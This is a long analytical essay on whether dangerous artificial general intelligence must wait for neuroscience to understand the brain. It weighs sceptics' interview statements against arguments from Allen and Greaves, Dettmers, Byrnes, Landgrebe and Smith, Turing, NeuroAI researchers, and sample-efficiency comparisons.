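# Does dangerous AI depend on understanding the human brain?

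## The claim and what it assumes

Some people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous argue that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence before scientists understand how the human brain produces intelligence. They believe scientists are still far from understanding this, so they conclude that an AI that could threaten humanity is a distant prospect and that work to prevent the threat has begun too early.

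Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 sceptics for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* and recorded the argument under the heading "AGI development is limited by neuroscience". The sceptics belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members ("EAs") use evidence and reasoning to decide where their money and time will do the most good. Many in the movement count AI among the gravest threats to human survival. The dispute matters in practice because money that goes to AI safety does not go to global health. One interviewee complained that AI safety had already become a close second in the movement's grantmaking.

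AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* defines it in nearly the same words, but experts have never agreed on one definition. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the kinds of definition that Google DeepMind researchers found in the literature in 2023. Some are based on likeness to the human brain, some on consciousness, and some on performance at cognitive tasks. Anyone who defines AGI by its likeness to the brain has already accepted part of the neuroscience argument, whereas a definition based on performance leaves open how the machine must work. AGI may even exist already under a performance definition. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four scholars there reached the "controversial conclusion"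 that current language models qualify.

### The interviews behind the claim

Trötzmüller looked for sceptics on the effective altruism subreddit, in two Slack channels and in the movement's Facebook group, inviting people who thought the concern about advanced AI was overblown. Trötzmüller asked respondents two screening questions and interviewed only those who said either that the development of general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside cases where bad actors use AI as a tool, or that effective altruists overrate AI safety as a cause.

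So a person who thought extinction quite plausible could still qualify just by believing that the cause gets too much attention. Trötzmüller said in a reply to a reader that many did. The wording also limits "dangerous" in these conversations to human extinction caused by the AI itself. The first question did not cover serious harm short of extinction, or deliberate misuse on any scale.

The participants were neither novices nor, for the most part, specialists. A quarter worked professionally with AI or machine learning, among them a doctoral student in computational neuroscience; another fifth did so as a small part of their job, and the remaining 55% did not. Sixty per cent had spent 50 hours or less in total on reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 15% had spent 150 hours or more. (Every share is a multiple of five per cent, which fits 20 answers better than 22.)

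Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up. Most of the statements in the post are lightly cleaned quotations, and a few are summaries that the speaker approved. All the statements under one heading may come from a single person, so the neuroscience heading could represent one interviewee. Trötzmüller also told a reader that the sample was biased in many ways, through the places of recruitment and the loss of people who replied late or lived in awkward time zones, and that nobody should treat it as representative. The interviews are good evidence that some effective altruists hold the belief and of how they express it, but they don't show how common it is.

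### Three statements under one heading

Three different thoughts stand under the neuroscience heading, and they do not support one another as neatly as the heading suggests.

The first speaker said that the speed of AI development so far gave no reason to expect human-level AI soon, and blamed "a rate-limiting effect of neuroscience and cognitive science". The speaker added that people must understand human intelligence first, and that AGI will not come before "a good understanding of what makes the brain work". Nobody under this heading asked for a full understanding, so pointing out that engineers seldom understand anything fully does not answer their claim. The speaker was judging AI progress as of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the systems that interviewees mentioned were GPT-3 and DALL-E.

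Another speaker said that biological intelligence is "stochastic and random and probabilistic", while AI runs on digital silicon. The speaker added that reproducing one second of brain activity takes an enormous amount of computation, and that nobody has begun to grasp how to translate it into transistors. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy a brain, but it is a difficulty for AI in general only if AI must reproduce what neurons do, which the speaker did not argue for. Elsewhere in the post, one interviewee made the same assumption about energy, and thought silicon would need incredible amounts of power to run anything as complex as a human mind.

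Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training automatically adjusts the strengths of those connections over a great many examples or trials, to reduce the network's errors or raise its reward. Nobody writes the finished behaviour by hand. The speaker had this in mind when describing present systems as "fancy nonlinear functions of training data", meaning complicated formulas fitted to examples. The speaker admitted being surprised by how much such formulas could do, and expected future systems to be more general than those of 2022, though not able to do "almost anything". The speaker then said that nobody has a real sense of how intelligence or consciousness comes from the brain, so it is unclear how far a computer simulation could go.

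This is the most careful of the three but the weakest objection, because if it is unclear how intelligence arises, nobody can rule out neural networks reaching it. The statement also conflates intelligence with consciousness. A system that plans well could do great damage whether or not it is conscious, so ignorance about consciousness bears on the danger only if intelligence depends on consciousness.

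Under a neighbouring heading, the same post describes the view that AGI needs some "missing ingredient". One interviewee held that statistical learning is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, and that progress in it doesn't indicate progress towards whatever is missing. But this person looked for the missing part in evolution and in having a body. So one can believe that present AI lacks something essential without believing that neuroscience will supply it.

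### The same belief among AI researchers

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed a different group in the same year. For the main study, described in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* (Gates, 2022), Gates emailed researchers who had papers at two large machine learning conferences, and the email did not mention risk. In 86 conversations of 40 to 60 minutes each, Gates asked when there would be an AI with the cognitive capacities to be a chief executive. About 39% of these researchers had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, so the group had not formed its views in reaction to effective altruism. Eleven further interviews, which Gates published first as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, bring the total to 97, and the *AI Risk Discussions website* has 83 public transcripts.

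In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, a computational neuroscientist makes an argument close to the neuroscience argument, but the crucial gap is in understanding the algorithms rather than the brain. The interviewee thought general AI was very unlikely with current methods and at least 50 years away. In their view, it would probably need agents with bodies that learn and perceive at the same time, perhaps on hardware whose circuits behave somewhat like neurons. Asked what else was missing, they named something more fundamental: "we don't understand what these algorithms are doing at all."

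The neuroscientist meant that researchers did not understand the artificial networks, and gave the example of adversarial images, pictures with small alterations that lead a network to absurd answers in a way quite unlike human vision. The neuroscientist argued that researchers can raise a network's scores for a while without knowing how it works, but will need that knowledge to get past the limits of a method. Gates objected that OpenAI and DeepMind kept producing unexpected results with systems they did not understand. The neuroscientist conceded that this might continue, but remained sceptical.

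The neuroscientist expected AI to stall for lack of understanding, but did not say that the missing understanding was of the brain. This view is easy to confuse with the claim that building AI requires understanding the brain, since both can be summarized as "we cannot build what we do not understand". But they call for different remedies. Research on the inner workings of artificial networks could address the neuroscientist's worry without any experiments on living brains.

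Trötzmüller and Gates (2023) turned the interviews into *AI Safety Arguments: An Interactive Guide*, a set of linked articles in which readers accept or reject an argument, choose their objection and read a reply. Separate chapters cover when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, how AI might be dangerous and the case for doing safety work. A reader who rejects one chapter's argument can go on to the next. Trötzmüller had reservations about the rigour of some of the arguments, but the division is sound, and it helps to divide the neuroscience argument into separate questions too.

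### Four premises

None of the interviewees set the argument out in steps. Put together from what they said, it needs these four:

1. AI can be dangerous, in the sense of threatening human extinction, only if it is AGI.
2. Nobody can build AGI without an understanding of the human brain.
3. That understanding is far off.
4. A danger that is far off does not justify much work today.

If all four hold, work on AI risk is premature. Each can fail while the other three stand.

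The first premise fails if a system well short of AGI could do the damage. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics thought so, and complained that the fixation on AGI hid "other catastrophic risks related to powerful narrow AI systems", which handle a limited range of tasks. The premise has some plausibility for human extinction but is much harder to defend for serious harm, where the neuroscientist in Gates's interviews did not believe it. That person put general AI half a century away but named military targeting as a present risk that could kill or harm large numbers of people automatically. Some writers avoid the problem by dropping AGI from the definition. *Response to Blake Richards* mentions the rival term "transformative AI", which people define by how strongly a system affects the world, not by what kind of system it is.

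The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which fails if engineers can reach general intelligence another way. Galois, a technology research company, draws a comparison with carmakers, who succeeded without studying horses much. Philosophers call the underlying idea multiple realizability, meaning that the same mental state or ability can exist in quite different materials. Galois also reports the opposite opinion, that AGI will need more brain-like models and better theories of how circuits of neurons behave. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, replies that our ignorance about the brain does not show that people could never build anything similar. That is true, but it does not refute Trötzmüller's first speaker, who said "not before" we understand the brain rather than "never".

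The third premise could fail if neuroscience suddenly sped up, and AI itself might cause that. The neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed said AI's main benefit is that it helps people understand the brain and cognition. If that is right, improvements in AI bring an adequate understanding of the brain closer, even if dangerous AI depends on that understanding. A forecast that extends the past pace of brain research would then predict it too late.

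The fourth premise is about priorities rather than brains. A person can accept a long wait and still want to start research early, because it may take decades or the forecast may be wrong. The premise is also indefinite unless "far off" is given as a number of years, and the sceptics did not agree on one. One of them called 50 to 60 years a short timeline, under which investment in AI safety "makes a lot of sense", and wanted less spending only if AGI was further away than that. According to another statement under the same heading, a 20-year timeline would justify a lot of effort even if success were unlikely.

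The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats the four as independent, should give only about 41% to all of them together. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not quite independent, as the case of AI speeding up neuroscience shows. If the argument fails, that does not prove AGI is near. AGI could still be a century away for reasons unrelated to neuroscience, such as a shortage of electricity or data.

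### What "understand the brain" can mean

The argument works only if "understanding the brain" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. One way to check comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who used the example of a cash register in his 1982 book *Vision* to argue that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition gives the right total for a basket of goods. The middle level is the procedure, or algorithm. The register might write numbers in decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure, which could be metal gears in an old register and chips in a new one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same procedure with neurons instead of chips. Knowing everything about the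 gears would not be enough to work out that the machine was adding, and someone who knew the procedure could build a second register without having seen the first one's gears.

Applied to the brain, the levels separate three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowing what problems the brain solves, such as recovering the shapes of objects from a flat image. The second is knowing the procedures it uses to solve them, including its rules for learning. The third is knowing how cells, synapses (the junctions between neurons) and chemistry carry out those procedures. A full understanding would cover all three for the entire brain.

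The interviewees do not keep these levels separate. The speaker who worried about translating billions of neurons into transistors was thinking of the physical machinery. The one who wanted a good understanding of "what makes the brain work" could have meant any of the three. That speaker mentioned cognitive science as well as neuroscience, and cognitive scientists often study reasoning and memory through behaviour alone. The theories of neural circuits that Galois describes fall between procedure and machinery.

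The argument fails if premises 2 and 3 refer to different levels of understanding, and the shift is easy to miss because each premise is most convincing at a different level. Premise 2 is most convincing about procedures, since it is at least plausible that a designer would need to know how a mind learns. Premise 3 is most convincing about the physical machinery, which has so many parts that full knowledge of it looks remote.

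Defenders can fairly reply that the levels are not fully independent. Marr himself granted that the choice of procedure can depend on the hardware that runs it. The brain's way of learning may make sense only for slow, noisy cells working in parallel. If so, nobody will find the procedure without studying the cells. But this is a claim about how brains happen to be organised, and it needs its own evidence.

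### The strict claim and the rate-limiting claim

Two versions of the argument remain, and different evidence is relevant to each. The strict claim is that dangerous AI is impossible until people fully understand the human brain. The rate-limiting claim is that AI can advance only about as fast as neuroscience, though full understanding may never be necessary.

The strict claim is that dangerous AI is impossible until the brain is completely understood. A single dangerous system built before then would refute it. The claim also implies that understanding 95% of the brain would leave dangerous AI as impossible as it is today, which is hard to believe. Trötzmüller's interviewees did not go that far. The first speaker came closest, saying that a good understanding must come first, which is a lower threshold.

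The rate-limiting claim borrows a term from chemistry, where the slowest step in a sequence of reactions sets the pace of the whole. But a slow step limits the overall rate only if the reaction has no other pathway. So the claim still depends on a version of premise 2, namely that every practical route to AGI requires neuroscience.

This claim is harder to test than the strict one, because it compares two speeds and there is no agreed unit for progress in neuroscience. A long period in which AI moved quickly while brain science moved slowly would count against it. A defender could reply that AI may still be using old ideas from neuroscience, which will eventually run out, or that the limit may take effect only late, so that systems improve quickly for years and then stop short of general intelligence. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews made the second point about AI progress in general,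 remarking that any curve that will later flatten looks exponential at the start. But a limit that takes effect at some unspecified later date is compatible with any amount of progress before then. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which abilities AI will fail to reach without new findings about the brain.

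## The view that the brain must be understood first

Trötzmüller's sceptics state the belief in a sentence or two. Other writers argue for it at length, and they share some premises: the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, nobody can yet explain how it works, and engineers rarely succeed by luck in building a machine they cannot specify. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in a comparison that Big Think repeats, likened engineering a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine. Without any theory of combustion or pressure, the blacksmith could measure every blade and still not know what the blades do, or which details he could safely leave out.

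Galois adds a historical argument. People have tended to explain the mind by comparing it to the most advanced technology of their day. Descartes used hydraulics, Helmholtz used telegraph wires in the nineteenth century, and people have used computers since the twentieth. The older comparisons failed, so the current one may fail too. This is a reason to be slightly less confident that the mind works like a computer. But computers can play chess and translate letters, and nobody ever built a hydraulic machine that could do either.

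The weakest shared point is the one about specification, because engineers train neural networks without specifying how the finished networks will work. A defender can answer that luck is still needed, but now to find a training method that leads to general intelligence.

The arguments below all concern machines that equal or surpass human intelligence, and they leave aside the harm that lesser systems could do.

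### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would so far surpass human intelligence that nobody could foresee what came next. Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves objected that running existing software faster would not be enough. They wrote that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a 2011 blog post on the dispute).

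*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' outline of the argument, lists two alternatives to understanding the brain in scientific detail: duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of the three routes was likely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves doubted the scientific route because of the "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. A computer chip repeats identical transistors in regular rows, but Allen and Greaves thought that evolution and experience had refined each circuit in the brain individually, so each closer look finds more variation to explain. They added that brain science cannot keep to an exponential schedule because its big discoveries arrive irregularly. One example was long-term potentiation,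 a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated activity.

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. His more substantial argument, extracted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, was that the genome holds too little information to specify every brain circuit separately. Separate designs for all the circuits would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes in total, but he counted only tens of millions of bytes of design information in the genome, from which the brain grows. He argued that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore come mostly from repetition, including about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He granted that learning adds much more information, but said that AI systems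 can learn too.

Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) had already objected to an earlier statement of this idea. The post accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements, but argues that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, differs from the next in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. Another problem is that the genome's size limits the length of the instructions for building a newborn brain, but not the time scientists will need to understand the result, because short instructions can produce something very hard to decipher.

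Kurzweil also remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This was more damaging, because the brake slows AI only if AI has to wait for brain science. Allen and Greaves needed to show that it does, but their case against building AI from scratch was the weakest part of the article. They called the AI of the time "narrow, rigid, and brittle", which was fair in 2011 but is hard to apply to language models that write both essays and computer programs. AI Impacts complained that they offered no measure of progress in either field, so a reader could not tell whether progress was too slow to meet the 2045 date.

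Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended the duplication route instead, arguing that scanning allows people to model and simulate systems they do not understand, so a copied brain might run before anyone could explain it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts Allen and Greaves's answer that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. That is right, and it applies to brain maps however good they become (the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes large advances). But knowing how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs is much less than knowing how a brain reasons, so even on Allen and Greaves's account, duplication would not require a full understanding.

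The brake is also most convincing for the kind of knowledge AI needs least. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes Allen and Greaves asking what it would take to understand the brain thoroughly "at a micro level". This is Marr's level of physical machinery. The software they had in mind needs the foundations of cognition, which are closer to his level of procedures, and finding more variety among cells does not show that the procedures are getting harder to find. The variety might even be noise around a simple rule. One reader of Kling's post pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had uncovered complexity that nobody knew was there. The history of science includes both kinds of case, so the brake is a reasonable expectation about neuroscience but hardly a law.

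### Dettmers on what a single neuron computes

Another objection to Kurzweil concerns his estimate of the brain's computing power. He dated human-level AI partly by asking when computers would match that power. Dettmers (2015), a specialist in deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, thought the estimate was far too low. According to Dettmers, Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each and by a firing rate of about 200 per second. This calculation leaves out whatever a neuron does between receiving a signal and firing.

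Neurons receive most of their signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Dendrites carry electric charge to the cell body, which fires when the total gets high enough, but they can also produce spikes of their own. Such a spike amplifies signals in neighbouring branches and can make the whole cell fire a moment later. Dettmers wrote that techniques were not good enough to show that these spikes matter for information processing until 2013. Once he included them, one neuron looked to him much like an entire small convolutional network, a type of artificial network used to recognise images. A single unit of a standard artificial network cannot solve the XOR problem, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together, but Galois reports that a single biological neuron can.

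Dettmers put the brain's computation at 10²¹ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per second, and reached it like this:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, explains what Dettmers's multiplication implies. The brain has 86 billion neurons, and the calculation uses 200 time steps per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 5 × 50, or 250, dendritic branches. The two remaining fives account for five recent time steps for the synapse and another five for the branch. So in every time step the computer performs an operation for each combination of a synapse, a branch and their recent states. Dettmers regarded the result as a lower bound because he had left out the work that proteins and genes do inside the cell. He then argued from the limits of computer hardware that a singularity this century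 was unlikely.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recommended the post but rejected the figure. In most of the formula's pairs of synapses and branches, the synapse does not sit on the branch, so there is no reason to compute anything for the pair. A program could process each synapse once, add up the effects along each branch and pass the totals on. That takes 10,000 plus 250 steps instead of 10,000 times 250, or about 240 times fewer. The program could also keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it instead of going back over 25 combinations of past moments. Most synapses are silent at any given time, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Together these reductions come to a factor of about 60,000, close to Byrnes's rough total of 50,000.

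Byrnes asked readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and treat the answer as Byrnes's estimate, since he was only showing that Dettmers had not established his own. He was less decisive about proteins and genes, where he relied on an earlier argument, which he admitted was not rigorous, that building brain-inspired AGI is far easier than understanding the brain. In a December 2025 note, he withdrew his support for many details early in the post but said he was more confident than ever in his criticism of the formula.

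Readers of the post objected that even if 10²¹ were correct, it would only be an upper limit on the computation that human-level AI needs, because Dettmers calculated how much computation it takes to do things the brain's way. He needed a lower limit to show that human-level AI is out of reach, since programmers might find shortcuts that evolution missed. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the analysis would be much more reasonable as a claim about whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer.

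By 2021 Dettmers had hardened his position. Byrnes reports a comment in which he stood by the post and said that he believed AGI to be "physically impossible with classical computers". Dettmers now stressed limits such as heat and the speed of light, and thought that hardware could realistically improve by two more orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. The brain estimate was still essential to the argument, though. A reader replied that machines capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second already existed, which left a thousandfold gap. If hardware improves a hundredfold, it falls short by a factor of ten, and an error of that size in the brain estimate would be enough to close the gap. Byrnes argued for an error thousands of times larger. (Dettmers also doubted that computers could move data fast enough to use their full speed, a point Byrnes left alone.)

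Dettmers's argument concerns the amount of computation and doesn't require anyone to understand the brain before building AI. But it resembles the complexity brake in one respect. Dettmers thought neuroscientific knowledge was doubling about every year, almost the opposite of what Allen and Greaves believed, but like them, he expected the goal to keep getting further away, because new findings about neurons kept raising the estimate of what a machine would have to match.

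### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capacity of the brain and the rest of the nervous system, which form a complex system, and nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce what it does.

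In this argument, a "complex" system is one whose parts change how they affect one another, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and whose behaviour depends on its history and situation. Past observations of such a system are not a representative sample of what it will do next, which is a problem for artificial neural networks because they learn from samples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that more data will not solve this, because the system will keep producing situations unlike those in the data.

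The fact that brains are physical objects does not prove that a computer can do whatever they do. A process can be entirely physical without being computable, and even a simple chaotic system can require an impractical amount of computation to predict more than a few steps ahead. A better reply to the second premise is that predicting what a particular brain will do next is different from having the abilities that brains have. A weather model loses track of the actual weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces realistic weather patterns. Similarly, a simulated brain might still think even if it soon diverged from the original.

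The main objection is that AGI need not model a brain. A chess program beats grandmasters without modelling how they think. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no computer can model the brain, but to conclude that no computer can be generally intelligent, they also need the premise that general intelligence requires a model of the brain or of something equally complex. They have a partial defence, since they treat language and social life as complex systems too, and a generally intelligent machine would have to cope with both. But people cope with conversation and politics without an accurate mathematical model of either, by relying on rough expectations and correcting them when they go wrong. Unless a machine has to do better than that, the impossibility of such a model does not rule out AGI.

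### Turing's Wager

An older argument for the difficulty of modelling the brain appears in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, defended the idea of thinking machines. Turing considered the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. He answered that the rules people consciously follow are different from the laws that describe how their bodies behave, and that failing to find such laws would not show that there are none.

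Turing described a program he had set up on a computer in Manchester using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried, and he had suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the attempt. The program followed exact laws that an observer would never find, so our inability to state the laws of human behaviour is no evidence that people lack them.

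Later writers turned the example into an argument about neuroscience called Turing's Wager. They argued that if nobody can infer even a tiny program from its behaviour, nobody will infer a detailed mathematical model of the far more complicated brain in any practical length of time. The example undermines Kurzweil's hope that the brain will be easy to understand because the genome is compact, since Turing's program was compact too. It is weaker against neuroscience as a whole, because Turing's observer sees only questions and answers, while neuroscientists can also record from inside the brain and trace its connections.

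The wager is about recovering a program that already exists. Someone writing a different program that does the same job, or a better one, does not face that problem. In the same paper, Turing proposed building a simple machine resembling a child's mind and then teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside.

### Which claim the arguments support

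Only Landgrebe and Smith defend a claim as absolute as the strict one, and their conclusion differs from it. Under the strict claim, dangerous AI becomes possible once people fully understand the brain. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI will remain impossible whatever neuroscientists discover, unless they find a computable model of the brain, which Landgrebe and Smith think cannot exist. If they are right, AGI will not arrive before people fully understand the brain, because it will never arrive. Extending their argument to dangerous AI requires the further assumption that nothing short of AGI could threaten human extinction.

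Allen and Greaves support the rate-limiting claim. They wrote that a singularity on Kurzweil's schedule would need much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts from their article). They made this a condition only for meeting that schedule, and allowed that a singularity might one day occur. Galois makes an even weaker claim, that the lack of theories of how circuits produce language and reasoning "may be the ultimate limiting factor" for human-like AGI.

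Dettmers's argument supports the rate-limiting claim only indirectly, because it treats computer hardware as the limit on progress. On his assumptions, better neuroscience might even bring AGI closer, if it showed which of a neuron's many operations a machine could skip.

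## The view that neuroscience holds what AI still lacks

Some people who build AI and some who study brains hold a milder view than Allen and Greaves's. They accept that AI can make some progress without neuroscience, but expect it to stall or stay limited unless researchers learn more about how brains work. This is a weak form of the rate-limiting claim. It is about AI's capabilities, and its defenders say little about whether capable AI would be dangerous.

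In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argued to research funders that neuroscience should drive progress in AI. "NeuroAI" is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to study the brain. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep neural networks. They did not say that anyone must fully understand the brain before AI can progress. They expected the hardest part to be working out which details of the brain's circuitry, physics and chemistry matter for AI and which engineers can ignore.

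### The argument from what animals can do

Zador and colleagues start from abilities that people share with other animals. In 2022 a program could beat anyone at chess, but engineers had yet to build an effective robot that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. Nor could any machine build a nest or forage for berries. They argue that adaptability and the ability to generalise from a few observations already exist in the circuits that link an animal's senses to its muscles, which have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and they quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that it works only because these older circuits support it. They conclude that matching the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work towards general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be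 much smaller.

They propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. In Turing's original test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the embodied version, a robotic or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish and rodents, and finally primates, comparing the artificial animals with recordings of real ones.

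The paper calls for funding to train researchers who are equally comfortable in neuroscience and engineering, build a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator, and support basic research on how neurons compute. The authors would benefit from this funding, which is a reason to check their forecast but isn't evidence against it.

The evolutionary argument has held up less well than the list of things robots cannot do. If abstract thought depends on an animal's grasp of the physical world, a system without that grasp should not get far in language or reasoning, but language models have got far in both. A defender can answer that these models relied on that grasp indirectly, by learning from text written by people with bodies. That may be right, but it would mean that engineers can also rely on it without having to recreate it.

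Zador and colleagues also discuss the common remark that nobody studies birds to build better planes. They reply that aviation pioneers did study birds, and that planes do not have to fly as birds do. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would be wise to study birds closely. This is a good reply when the goal is to match animals, but it is weaker for AI that is useful or harmful through abilities that animals lack.

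### What changed after large language models

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) restated the case after a workshop in August 2025. The 2022 paper had called language models surprisingly cogent, but took their success partly as a sign of how easily people see intelligence in a conversation partner. The 2026 report says they perform at or above human level on diverse language tasks and have some ability to reason, though small changes to a problem can still cause them to make mistakes.

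So the argument now relies more on the need for a body. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and hypothesise that "actual" general intelligence requires a body that acts on its surroundings. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has such a body. But all of those agents also eat and breathe, so this is weak evidence that intelligence requires a body. If AGI is defined by performance, a simulation that did all the same tasks would also count as AGI.

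The participants disagreed. The introduction says that language models seem to have an internal model of the world, while the neurobiologist Michael Stryker writes in a personal statement that they have none. The report also lists NeuroAI's weaknesses, including a shortage of visible success stories, a lack of theorems about what the approach can guarantee, and indifference among mainstream AI researchers. It names as a threat that current methods may dominate so fast that they leave no room for NeuroAI. This is in some tension with the expectation that those methods will stall, although a field can lose its students and money long before anyone learns whether that expectation was right.

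Both papers describe much the same gaps between brains and machines. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) name several in a survey from a neuroscience course at the University of Georgia.

### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency means how much a learner achieves from a given amount of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Developers trained the language model Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The models therefore took in between 150,000 and 400,000 tokens for every word the child heard. (The post calls this roughly four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five.)

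The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), counts the words a person takes in by adulthood instead. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. Patel compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the leading models. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, though his figures give a range from about 50,000-fold to a millionfold.

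The LessWrong post argues that such comparisons are mostly unfair, because they set a person with years of experience against a network that starts from nothing. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer use what they knew about the world. Ladders no longer looked like ladders, and objects became plain blocks. When the main visual cues were hidden together, people needed over twenty minutes instead of under two. People learn new games quickly largely because they already know what ladders and keys are for.

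Some of that knowledge could come from evolution, in which case an AI's training has to make up for millions of years of evolution as well as one childhood. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it, and Kurzweil made a similar argument about the brain's circuits. Patel puts the genome at three gigabytes and a leading model at terabytes, but allows that evolution may have supplied a good learning method and good goals for learning. He adds that the gap persists after a model's basic training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill.

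The child also sees, hears and touches things, and counting this input can put the child ahead of the model. The post assumes that each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying around 10 bits per second, and adds only 20% for the second eye because the two views overlap, for a total of 12 million bits per second. Over 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received 15 times as much. But Patel puts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which leaves the model about a thousandfold ahead. There is no agreed way to convert what an eye sends into tokens, and whether the child or the model has received more data depends on the method used.

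Blind people provide better evidence than either conversion. Steven Byrnes, who criticised Dettmers's formula, commented on the post that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. If people can lack most sensory data with little loss of general intelligence, the data probably don't explain why people learn quickly.

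The post's other explanation is size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters (adjustable connection strengths) in Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, and larger models learn more from each example. Patel tests this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computation optimally between N and D, the last two terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would reduce the middle term to zero, so the data term could double without raising the error. Because D has such a small exponent, doubling that term means using about 12 times less data. The exact factor is slightly smaller because the terms are not exactly equal,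 and Patel puts it at about ten. Even infinite size would therefore close only a small part of a gap of 50,000 or more, if the formula still holds so far from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Brains may follow a different curve. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, Gwern speculates that brains combine enormous size with extremely large learning steps, and proposes training artificial networks the same way.

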